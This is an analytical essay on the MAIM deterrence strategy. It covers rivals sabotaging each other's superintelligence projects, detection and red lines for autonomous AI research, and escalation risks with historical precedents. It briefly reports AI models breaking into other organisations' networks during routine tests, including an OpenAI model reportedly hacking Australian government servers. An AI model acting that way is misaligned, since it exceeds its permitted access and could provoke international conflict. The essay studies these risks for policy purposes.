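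American policy is already moving towards more secure data centres. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for high-security data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies that can withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" (quoted in GovCIO Media, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*). *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (Rajic, November 2026) urged policymakers to consider the physical protection of data centres more generally. China might find it hard to tell from outside whether a secure military site is part of a bid for superintelligence.

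Mazarr wants both countries to do the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. He wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI progress. In his view, a state that knows nobody can cripple its AI has less reason to panic. The disagreement is largely about how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single project lets one country dominate the others. If he is right, hardening is sensible and there is little need for sabotage. But if an intelligence recursion could produce a sudden leap, a rival would have strong reason to fear a well-protected project.

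### Limiting the damage

The remaining measures are meant to reduce the harm if a state does attack and the chance that it attacks the wrong target.

Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres to be far from cities, as missile silos were. Hendrycks told Frazier that nuclear planners came to prefer military targets to cities, a principle called city avoidance, and that he didn't want MAIM to become "mutually assured human destruction". If a data centre shares its electricity supply with a city, even a limited attack on the supply could harm the city's residents. Remote sites would save lives, but they might also make leaders more willing to order an attack. That willingness helps deterrence by making the threat more believable, but it is a drawback if leaders act on a false alarm.

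They also want states to keep dangerous AI projects separate from ordinary services. Two of the three sites hit in the Yandex strikes hosted both everyday cloud services and AI work, and Russians across the country had trouble sending emails, making payments and navigating. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites in the Gulf. If a superpower ran a recursion in the same buildings as its banks' computer systems, a rival could not stop the recursion without disrupting the banks.

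Datacenters running a recursion may be difficult to tell apart from those serving customers, because both tasks consist largely of running many copies of a finished model. The same chips could answer the public's questions one day and do AI research the next, so a datacenter's declared purpose would prove little.

This is why the plan also needs transparency. A state that can see what its rival's data centres are doing has less reason to attack a harmless one, and the threat of sabotage gives it some leverage to demand that transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over member countries in North America and Europe. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day check a data centre without revealing its secrets, though governments would first have to trust the technology. Like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty,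 Open Skies has lost its most important members, with the United States leaving in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

Much of the criticism of MAIM starts from its name. Critics list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and observe that AI doesn't meet them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works differently and has to meet different conditions.

| | MAD | MAIM |
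|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that could give one state a strategic monopoly or escape control |
| When rivals respond | After the attack | Before the dangerous AI exists |
| What the offender loses | Its cities and much of its population | The project, and more if rivals climb the ladder |
| What must stay vulnerable | Populations | AI projects |
| What the deterring state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | A way to disable the project |
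| Whether it must know or reveal who attacked | It must know whom to retaliate against | Hendrycks and Khoja say it need not reveal itself |
| How long it must last | Indefinitely | Some years |

The original paper was less clear about this, and its conclusion calls sabotage a "retaliatory response". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja said plainly that MAIM is about pre-emption, and compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison fits MAIM's purpose better than MAD does. But unlike Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state that sabotages either one relies on its own nuclear forces to limit the response, so MAIM still depends on MAD.

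Unlike retaliation, a pre-emptive strike risks provoking an attack that might otherwise never have come. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to AGI, models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if the prize is greater than (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the attacker's loss from making the attempt. With I at 1 and D at 100, the prize must exceed about 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, and 910 if it has a 10% chance. When both sides have weapons that would survive an attack, π is low, so both can wait rather than strike first.

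Waiting is risky in the AI race the paper models, because nobody could credibly threaten to retaliate against a leader that already had AGI. A nuclear power can carry out its threat after an attack, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act before it is certain the danger is real. This is why Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by going first.

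Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, the ability to identify an attacker. A state that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever would be responsible for the failure. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous warning is easy to misread because large training runs sometimes fail on their own. A developer that mistook the sabotage for a software fault would simply try again, so secret sabotage can delay a project without warning its owner. A clear warning would avoid that problem, but it would also give the owner someone to blame.

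### Buying time

MAD has had to last for as long as nuclear weapons have existed in large numbers. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only to hold off destabilising superintelligence projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that each can verify. The original paper also says the standoff is not meant to last for decades.

This lower standard makes some objections less serious, such as that data centres may be easier to protect in 2040 or that a very determined state could eventually get around the threat. If a project arrives three years late because its owner spent heavily on protection, the threat has partly succeeded. But the lower standard doesn't make a single failure any less damaging. If one state obtained superintelligence during those years and used it to secure a strategic monopoly, its rivals would have no second chance.

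The value of the delay also depends on what governments do with it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and they think the threat of sabotage would provide one. A government that knows its rivals can wreck its projects may prefer to let them inspect those projects. It could also hide its projects better, so the plan depends on secrecy being slower and more expensive than inspections.

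## Would a rival see the danger in time and be able to stop it?

The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if that state expects its rivals to notice a dangerous project and stop it. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) doubt that rivals could do either, and some doubt that a failed project would hurt a racing state enough to deter it. Most of them wrote within six months after *Superintelligence Strategy* was published in March 2025, when AI led very little AI research. AI leads much more of it now, so their argument about when a rival should act can now be checked.

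### What can a rival see?

A government can learn a good deal about a rival's chips and data centres from satellites and spies. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to how close the rival is to superintelligence. A better algorithm can get the same result from fewer chips, and it doesn't show up in a satellite image.

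His example is DeepSeek R1. The Chinese company developed it for much less than comparable American models cost, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. Yet DeepSeek had hidden very little, and only weeks before had published a strong earlier model with a technical report. The case shows that a government can miss even public progress, and it would presumably be more likely to miss a project whose owner wanted to hide it.

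A government can also see a danger that isn't there. Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling high-end chips and ordering sabotage, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. False alarms would be common even with good analysts. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, the most capable kind. Suppose one of twelve was making a bid for dominance, and Chinese analysts judged each laboratory correctly 90% of the time. They would probably identify that laboratory, but on average they would also wrongly suspect about one of the other eleven, so about half of their alarms would be false.

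The United States and China can't monitor each other's AI projects equally well. Security at American laboratories is lax, while the Chinese state watches its own citizens closely and can require companies to help it. Outsiders learn a lot from the many models Chinese companies release openly, but the companies could stop releasing them. If China can see more than the United States, the threat of sabotage will restrain American projects more than Chinese ones, and a balance of power depends on it restraining both.

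Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would improve visibility by pushing states towards inspections. But Arnold points out that the AI-assisted inspections in the original plan rely on tools that don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, is more hopeful about detection in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He argues that if AI improved slowly, China would have plenty of time to notice, but the United States might never get far enough ahead to dominate it. If AI improved extremely fast, the United States might succeed before China noticed. He expects progress to superintelligence to take months to years, which would probably be fast enough to be dangerous but slow enough to detect. MAIM depends on this middle case and would fail in the "fast takeoff" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014,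 which lasts minutes, hours or days.

China might also see an American project clearly but misjudge the danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

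### When should it act?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis criticises this choice in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to developing the most advanced AI.

Abecassis wants a red line that a state must cross to get what its rivals fear, and that the rivals can monitor and explain clearly. He thinks recursion is about the last point at which a rival could still react. AIs that write software on their own can also do AI research, so a state could switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one very quickly. Nuclear negotiators face a similar problem with "breakout", the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep that time at a year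 or more. With AI, the switch might require only new instructions to AIs that are already running.

A state could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing.

Rivals could act earlier, when a state develops a model capable of autonomous research. But developers improve many abilities at once, so almost any leading model built for programmers would also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good a model will be, and they can improve it considerably after training. A rival that set its threshold this early would be threatening most advanced AI, including ordinary commercial models.

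Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage as leverage for inspections, but the threat works only if rivals can tell when a state has crossed the line, and they may need inspections to tell. Spies could solve this problem by learning enough to make the first threats believable. Otherwise, Abecassis thinks a rival would have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI.

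His own solution is to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which are easier to monitor. States would then have to give up or postpone many of AI's benefits, which would be close to the moratorium that the 2025 paper rejected.

Hendrycks and Khoja have two main replies. First, in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to disrupt it. If it turned out to be faster, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier limits. Second, a threat can deter without an exact trigger. Delaney's example is Russian jets flying near NATO countries. Nobody has said exactly what a jet must do before NATO shoots it down, but the risk probably makes Russia more careful.

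The example shows that a state can be vague about how it will respond, but is less helpful for cases where the state doesn't know what has happened. NATO can follow a jet on radar, whereas a recursion might look from outside like any other busy data centre.

AI researchers disagree about red lines for autonomous research. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), even supporters saw practical problems. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real danger. Another, who used to work at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

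### How close is fully autonomous research?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Humans supervised the work, so this was not a recursion, but it was a large change for six months.

A calculation shows why the last part of the change could matter most. Suppose AI does its share of the research, a, 100 times faster than humans would, humans do the rest at their usual speed, and the steps happen one after another. Research as a whole then runs 1 / ((1 − a) + a/100) times faster than before.

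| AI's share of the work | Overall speed of research |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 91% | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

These figures don't measure Anthropic's speed, since leading a project is different from doing all of its work, and experiments also take time and chips. But the figures give Hendrycks and Khoja some support. As long as humans do most of the work, they slow the whole process, so rivals have less to fear.

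If AI did 91% of the work, a company's research would run ten times faster, but the company could still truthfully say that the research was not fully autonomous. A rival that waited for full autonomy would therefore act too late. A useful red line would have to limit AI's share of the work, or the speed of progress, well before that point. Either would be very difficult to measure from abroad.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published evidence in November 2026 that a rival's information would also go out of date quickly. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. On tasks that mostly involve software, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a spy agency with six-month-old information would underestimate a rival's time horizon by a factor of about three. Success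 on such tasks doesn't prove that a model could run a research programme. METR also reported that these abilities are getting harder to measure, even though it has far better access to the models than a foreign spy agency would normally have.

Outsiders probably couldn't see the final step to full autonomy. A data centre would use about the same amount of electricity whether a person or an AI chose the next experiment. Outsiders might notice a company moving chips from paying customers to its own research, or hiring fewer researchers, but both could have innocent explanations. A sudden leap in the company's models would be better evidence, though it might come too late, and the company could keep those models secret.

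The best evidence would come from people inside the company, who would know whether anyone still checked the AIs' work. Outsiders know that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research because Anthropic published the figure, and a real threat of sabotage would give companies a reason to stop publishing them.

### Would the attack work?

A country that retaliates with nuclear missiles can be almost certain of doing terrible damage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that an attack on an AI project would be nearly as reliable. The owner could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere.

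The model is especially hard to destroy because the owner can store copies of its weights in many places. Developers also save copies during training and watch the model's performance closely, so Abecassis expects that they would eventually notice any damage and go back to an earlier copy. Interrupting a recursion is easier than erasing the model because a recursion needs enough chips to run thousands of copies at once.

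Delaney suggests that sabotage could also work by destroying trust in a model. If China secretly tampered with an American model, or merely claimed that it had, the United States might not dare to use it for military tasks. Restoring an earlier copy wouldn't help unless the owner knew which copies were safe.

A rival could also steal the weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment on their essay that theft is arguably a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might preserve the balance of power, but it would do nothing to prevent loss of control, since two countries would then have the dangerous model. Even with the stolen model, China might remain behind because it has fewer chips to run it on.

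The dispersal of targets is a more serious problem for a saboteur. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers are learning to train models across several sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will make powerful AI easier to build.

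Copies of a finished model can work in separate places fairly easily, but training a new model is harder to spread out because the chips have to exchange a great deal of data. A saboteur might therefore have the best chance of causing delay when the AIs start to train their successor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are still very exposed because their data centres are huge and their security is poor. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They could do this without finding every data centre, but a project could still use the chips it already had.

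AI projects may become less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making American AI more resilient, partly so that its progress isn't disrupted. If both superpowers did this, each would be less able to stop the other.

### What did Stuxnet achieve?

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant is the best-known precedent for this kind of sabotage. Abecassis notes that even this successful attack probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

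Experts disagree about how long the worm delayed Iran's program. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the worm had done little to slow enrichment and may even have helped Iran in the long run by exposing its weaknesses. Iran kept enriching uranium. It accepted strict limits through negotiation, and it is hard to say how much the sabotage contributed to that.

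A similar attack on AI chips might achieve less. Iran's centrifuges were similar machines in one plant, while AI chips come in different designs and several companies run them at many sites. Operators might also notice an attack and shut down their systems before it spread.

Suppose that a project needs a year's work from all its chips and can't replace any that it loses. Losing 11% of them at the start would delay it by about six weeks, losing a third would delay it by six months, and losing half would delay it by a year. A saboteur could cause a longer delay by hitting something that all the chips depend on, but the owner would have every reason to protect it.

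But a short delay matters more in AI than it did in Iran. If China is only about six months behind, a six-month delay could wipe out the American lead. The sabotage wouldn't have to end the American project, but China would have to keep working at full speed while the United States recovered. That might preserve the balance between them without making either country's AI safer.

In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, people playing the two governments often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both sides down, but he had not seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, halt AI development. He admits that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the players and organisers believed about sabotage, so they are weak evidence about real attacks.

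### How likely must failure be?

Even effective sabotage may not deter a state that has little to lose by trying. Rehman and his RAND colleagues raise this objection because they think a sabotaged state ends up only slightly worse off than one that halts.

Suppose that, compared with halting voluntarily, a state gains V if its project succeeds and loses K if rivals stop it. If p is the probability that rivals stop the project, racing is worth (1 − p)V − pK more than halting. The threat deters a state that decides by expected value only if this is negative, which requires p to be greater than V / (V + K).

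If V is 10 and K is 1, rivals must have more than a 91% chance of stopping the project. If K is also 10, they need just over 50%. Rehman and his colleagues in effect argue that K is close to zero, so almost any realistic chance of sabotage would be too low.

To stop a project, rivals must notice it, decide to act and succeed. If each step is equally likely once the previous one has happened, a 91% chance of stopping the project requires about a 97% chance at each step, and a 50% chance requires about 79%. Small doubts about each step can therefore greatly weaken the threat.

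If rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, K is larger, because an attack might destroy some of the ordinary AI industry that a more cautious state would keep. V is also smaller, because a state that holds back can still benefit from AI. Rivals could raise K further by threatening things unrelated to AI, as Abecassis thinks they would probably have to, but that would be more dangerous.

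V also depends on what the rival does. If the United States expects China to build superintelligence while America holds back, then winning also saves America from Chinese domination. If this raises V from 10 to 30 while K stays at 10, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the United States rises from 50% to 75%. The threat therefore works much better if China also accepts limits on its own AI. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to this if it was worried enough to attack American projects.

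Deterrence is weaker if sabotage only delays the project. Suppose a sabotaged state can still finish later and get half of V. With V at 10 and K at 1, the state would gain 5 and lose 1 even if sabotage were certain, so it would still go ahead. With K at 10, rivals would need at least a 67% chance of success to deter it. A delay would deter the state more if it allowed a rival to catch up, since finishing later would then be worth much less.

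Real leaders don't decide by expected value alone. Abecassis thinks cautious leaders might give up a project even when the formula favoured it, because they would not want to lose a huge investment or start a conflict. But fear of a rival could make them accept risks they would normally avoid.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat of attack that fails to deter a state from racing might still slow it down by making it spend money on protection. However, Mazarr and his colleagues point out that if the state reached superintelligence before it was attacked, it could then prevent the attack. The threat therefore also gives a racing state a reason to hurry, perhaps by doing less safety work.

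Delaney sees about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives the whole strategy about a 25% chance of working. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly the odds fall when every step has to succeed.

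The first two figures imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage. Even if a six-month delay counted as stopping the project, that chance would be too low to deter the United States in any of the examples above. With V at 10, K would have to be about 14 to deter it, so the United States would have to fear losing more than it hoped to win. Delaney expects it to back down because of the risk of war, which could easily do that much damage.

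## Would the threat of sabotage prevent a war or start one?

Delaney expects the United States to back down after serious Chinese sabotage because its leaders would fear a world war. If they fought back instead, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would have started the kind of war it is meant to prevent. MAIM's defenders reply that a race to superintelligence would bring this danger anyway, and that clear rules would reduce it. As far as anyone knows, no state has ever sabotaged a rival's attempt at superintelligence, so the evidence comes from theory, attacks on nuclear programmes and a few recent incidents.

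### How an attack could get out of hand

A state might attack too early, even if it reasons carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's strategic monopoly would do the state 100 units of harm, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing the monopoly and a 5% chance of starting a war that would do equal harm. The state then does better by attacking whenever it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival's project is dangerous. If it attacked at that threshold, nine out of ten of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

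In their 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

The target might also misread a cyberattack. Intruders have to get into a network before they can disrupt anything, and the break-in looks much the same whether they want to copy a file, slow a training run or prepare for war. A government that finds foreign hackers in its systems has to guess their intent, and it has good reason to assume the worst. Ben Buchanan described this problem in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

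AI has made the guessing harder, because an AI may now break into a network without orders from any government. According to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their models had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during routine tests. In September, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, news came out that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, took this as the first sign that AI could commit hostile acts without a political decision.

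Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had broken into a Chinese AI company, Beijing might have concluded that the United States was sabotaging its research, especially if both governments had announced that they were ready to sabotage each other. American officials might not have known what had happened either. A direct line between the governments would help Washington explain such an accident, but Beijing would still have to believe the explanation.

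A physical attack would be much harder to mistake for an accident and more likely to bring retaliation. Nuclear powers do sometimes carry out limited attacks on each other. India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's territory in May 2025 and stopped after four days. But the target of a MAIM attack would have just lost a project it considered vital, and might expect more missiles. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think war becomes more likely if the rival's AIs are visibly improving themselves very quickly.

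### When would a state attack first?

The most detailed study of this question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They examined three scenarios in which the arrival of AGI might tempt a state to use force, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This is consistent with Delaney's guesses, which imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, because most sabotage need not lead to war.

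RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes from it at length in his newsletter. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the risk of an attack depends on four things:

- how the balance of power will shift, including how far and how fast
- how well an attack would work
- what the attack would cost
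- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. It is less likely if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, since a state that is behind can then hope to catch up.

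At present, the second and third conditions weigh against an attack on either superpower, because sabotage might delay a project by only a few months and both countries have nuclear weapons. The first condition is also weaker if Delaney is right that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, partly because states can keep their launch systems off any outside network. The fourth is harder to judge. China and the United States have many disputes, but neither government acts as though war were certain.

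All four conditions depend on what leaders believe, which creates a difficulty for MAIM. Its threat is credible only if policymakers know how powerful AI may become, because no government would threaten a rival's AI project unless it thought the project could decide who dominates the world. But Clark points out that learning how powerful AI may become could also make policymakers more inclined to attack, which would make a war more likely.

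According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could lead leaders to attack because they feared the worst, or to hold back because they couldn't tell how large or how close the danger was. Past leaders have often preferred to wait, but they usually had more time.

Burdette and Demelash also found that an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI can use it in the attack, and its lead will shrink if it waits. A trailing state has weaker weapons and can still hope to catch up. Most discussion of MAIM concerns the trailing state, usually China, sabotaging the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger comes later, when the leader has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it. Supporters of MAIM can reasonably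 answer that this is a reason to prevent the monopoly.

### Does the danger come from the race itself?

Hendrycks and Khoja think Rehman and his colleagues have confused self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state that tries to dominate everyone else is the coercive one, and sabotage is a proportionate response. They write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, sabotage gives states a safer way to act on a fear that would otherwise lead to something worse.

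*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives this reply some theoretical support. In its model, when two states face each other only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even if nobody has written a doctrine. When the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI with the wrong goals, cooperation can become worthwhile for both states.

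The most dangerous time may be the uncertain period before AGI, when nobody knows who is ahead. Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. This would count against MAIM, which tries to buy time and so would lengthen the uncertain period. If each year brought a 2% chance of a false alarm that led to war, the total risk would be about 10% over five years and 18% over ten. But faster development also has risks, including less time to learn how to control the AI.

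Hendrycks and Khoja want escalation ladders, inspections and talks about red lines to replace what they call "unstructured preemption". This should make any single attack less likely to lead to war. There is some evidence that the lower rungs, such as cyberattacks, are fairly safe. Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published survey experiments in 2019 in which Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a physical attack that did comparable damage. But the respondents were not responsible for defending a country, and the experiments did not involve a project that a government thought essential to its survival.

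Making sabotage safer may also make it more common, which is a harder problem. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt" a rival's superintelligence project, and they welcome the change because it would help governments justify sabotage. But it would also remove one of the reasons governments have to refrain from sabotage.

In the earlier example, where sabotage had a 25% chance of starting a war, the state would attack only if it saw more than a 50% chance that the project was dangerous. If a clear escalation ladder reduced the chance of war to 5%, the state would attack at anything above a 10% chance of danger. The total risk of war would still fall unless attacks became more than five times as common, but many more harmless projects would be attacked. Cold War strategists noticed a similar effect, which they called the stability–instability paradox.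 If both sides feel sure that a conflict won't become nuclear, they may be more willing to start a small one.

Escalation ladders could also make a state with a harmless AI project look hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its AI projects and ignores demands for transparency after several lesser attacks, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a state with a harmless project would probably harden it after an attack too, and might not want to open its data centres to its attacker. Its rival would then escalate further, more confident that the state was hostile even though the evidence was no better.

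The reply is right that the race creates much of the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM reduces the total danger. MAIM does so only if the rules restrain attacks more than the new norm encourages them. Burdette and Demelash prefer to make attacks less rewarding by spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres. Mazarr also favours resilience, as do Frelinger and Mueller. All of them would give up some of the vulnerability that MAIM relies on, hoping that frightened leaders would then see less reason to attack.

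### What earlier preventive strikes show

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme. They reported in 2010 that states were more likely to do either if they had recently fought the other country, or if it had a highly autocratic government or very different foreign policy interests. This fits the RAND finding that expectations of conflict matter. Individual cases provide more detail about why leaders held back and what happened when they attacked.

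In the early 1960s, when China was building its first atomic bomb, the United States faced a question similar to the one MAIM poses. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in a 2000 article in the journal *International Security*. President Kennedy took the threat very seriously, and in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to stop the Chinese programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

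The decision looks wise now. State Department analysts had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power very much, and that an attack would probably only delay that arsenal. American intelligence also wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant might not have stopped it. The case shows that a superpower can decide against a preventive strike, even on a hostile country that can't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because American leaders held back partly because they thought one Chinese bomb would not be decisive.

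On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, shortly before it was due to start operating. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the strike but imposed no sanctions. The strike itself was very successful, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011, using Iraqi sources, that it led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb. That effort relied on enriching uranium at hidden sites, and it was well advanced when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Historians still disagree about how close Osirak would have brought Iraq to a weapon. For MAIM, the case suggests that a state whose visible project is attacked may start a hidden one, which is harder to stop.

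The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are the closest precedent Hendrycks and Khoja offer. Israel attacked first, bombing nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. On 22 June the United States struck three sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar the next day, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

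Both governments seem to have used something like an escalation ladder in those last days, with Iran retaliating in a way that satisfied its honour and killed no Americans. That supports the idea that limited retaliation can end a confrontation. But the results of the attack were unclear. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that it had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

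None of the targets in these cases was a peer with a secure nuclear arsenal. China had no bomb when the United States considered attacking it, and neither Iraq nor Iran had one when it was attacked. The cases are therefore much better evidence about how long sabotage delays a programme than about whether a nuclear superpower would tolerate it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which Rendall and colleagues mention, is closer in that respect. Both sides had nuclear weapons, and the United States was willing to risk war to stop the Soviet Union from placing missiles in Cuba. Kennedy rejected his military advisers' proposal for air strikes and chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. Soviet troops in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that American intelligence didn't know about, so an invasion could easily have become nuclear. The crisis supports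 Hendrycks and Khoja's preference for starting with the mildest effective measure. It also shows the danger of harsher measures, because the United States would have attacked without knowing those weapons were there.

### Data centres as wartime targets

Data centres have already become targets in ordinary wars. Amazon reported that Iranian drone attacks on its Gulf sites in March 2026 caused structural damage, power loss and water damage from putting out fires. It could not restore all its customers' data. An AI developer could avoid losing its model weights by keeping copies elsewhere, but it would still lose the chips and the building.

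These attacks provide little evidence about whether striking a data centre starts a war, because Iran and the United States were already fighting one. Russia and Ukraine were also already at war when Ukraine attacked Yandex in October, though those attacks show that hitting data centres inside a nuclear power doesn't always bring a nuclear response. Russia and Ukraine seem to have treated each other's data centres as ordinary infrastructure. Russia might have reacted differently to an attack on a data centre it believed essential to its survival.

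The wartime attacks also make it more plausible that norms will change as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Governments may get used to attacks on data centres well before they agree on which projects are dangerous enough to justify one.

### A false alarm over a Chinese ship

An American false alarm in spring 2026 came closer to a confrontation with China. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made it public on 18 September in a CNN exclusive, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

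Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises CNN's account, which draws on four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the military's usual format, which apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and stopped the operation.

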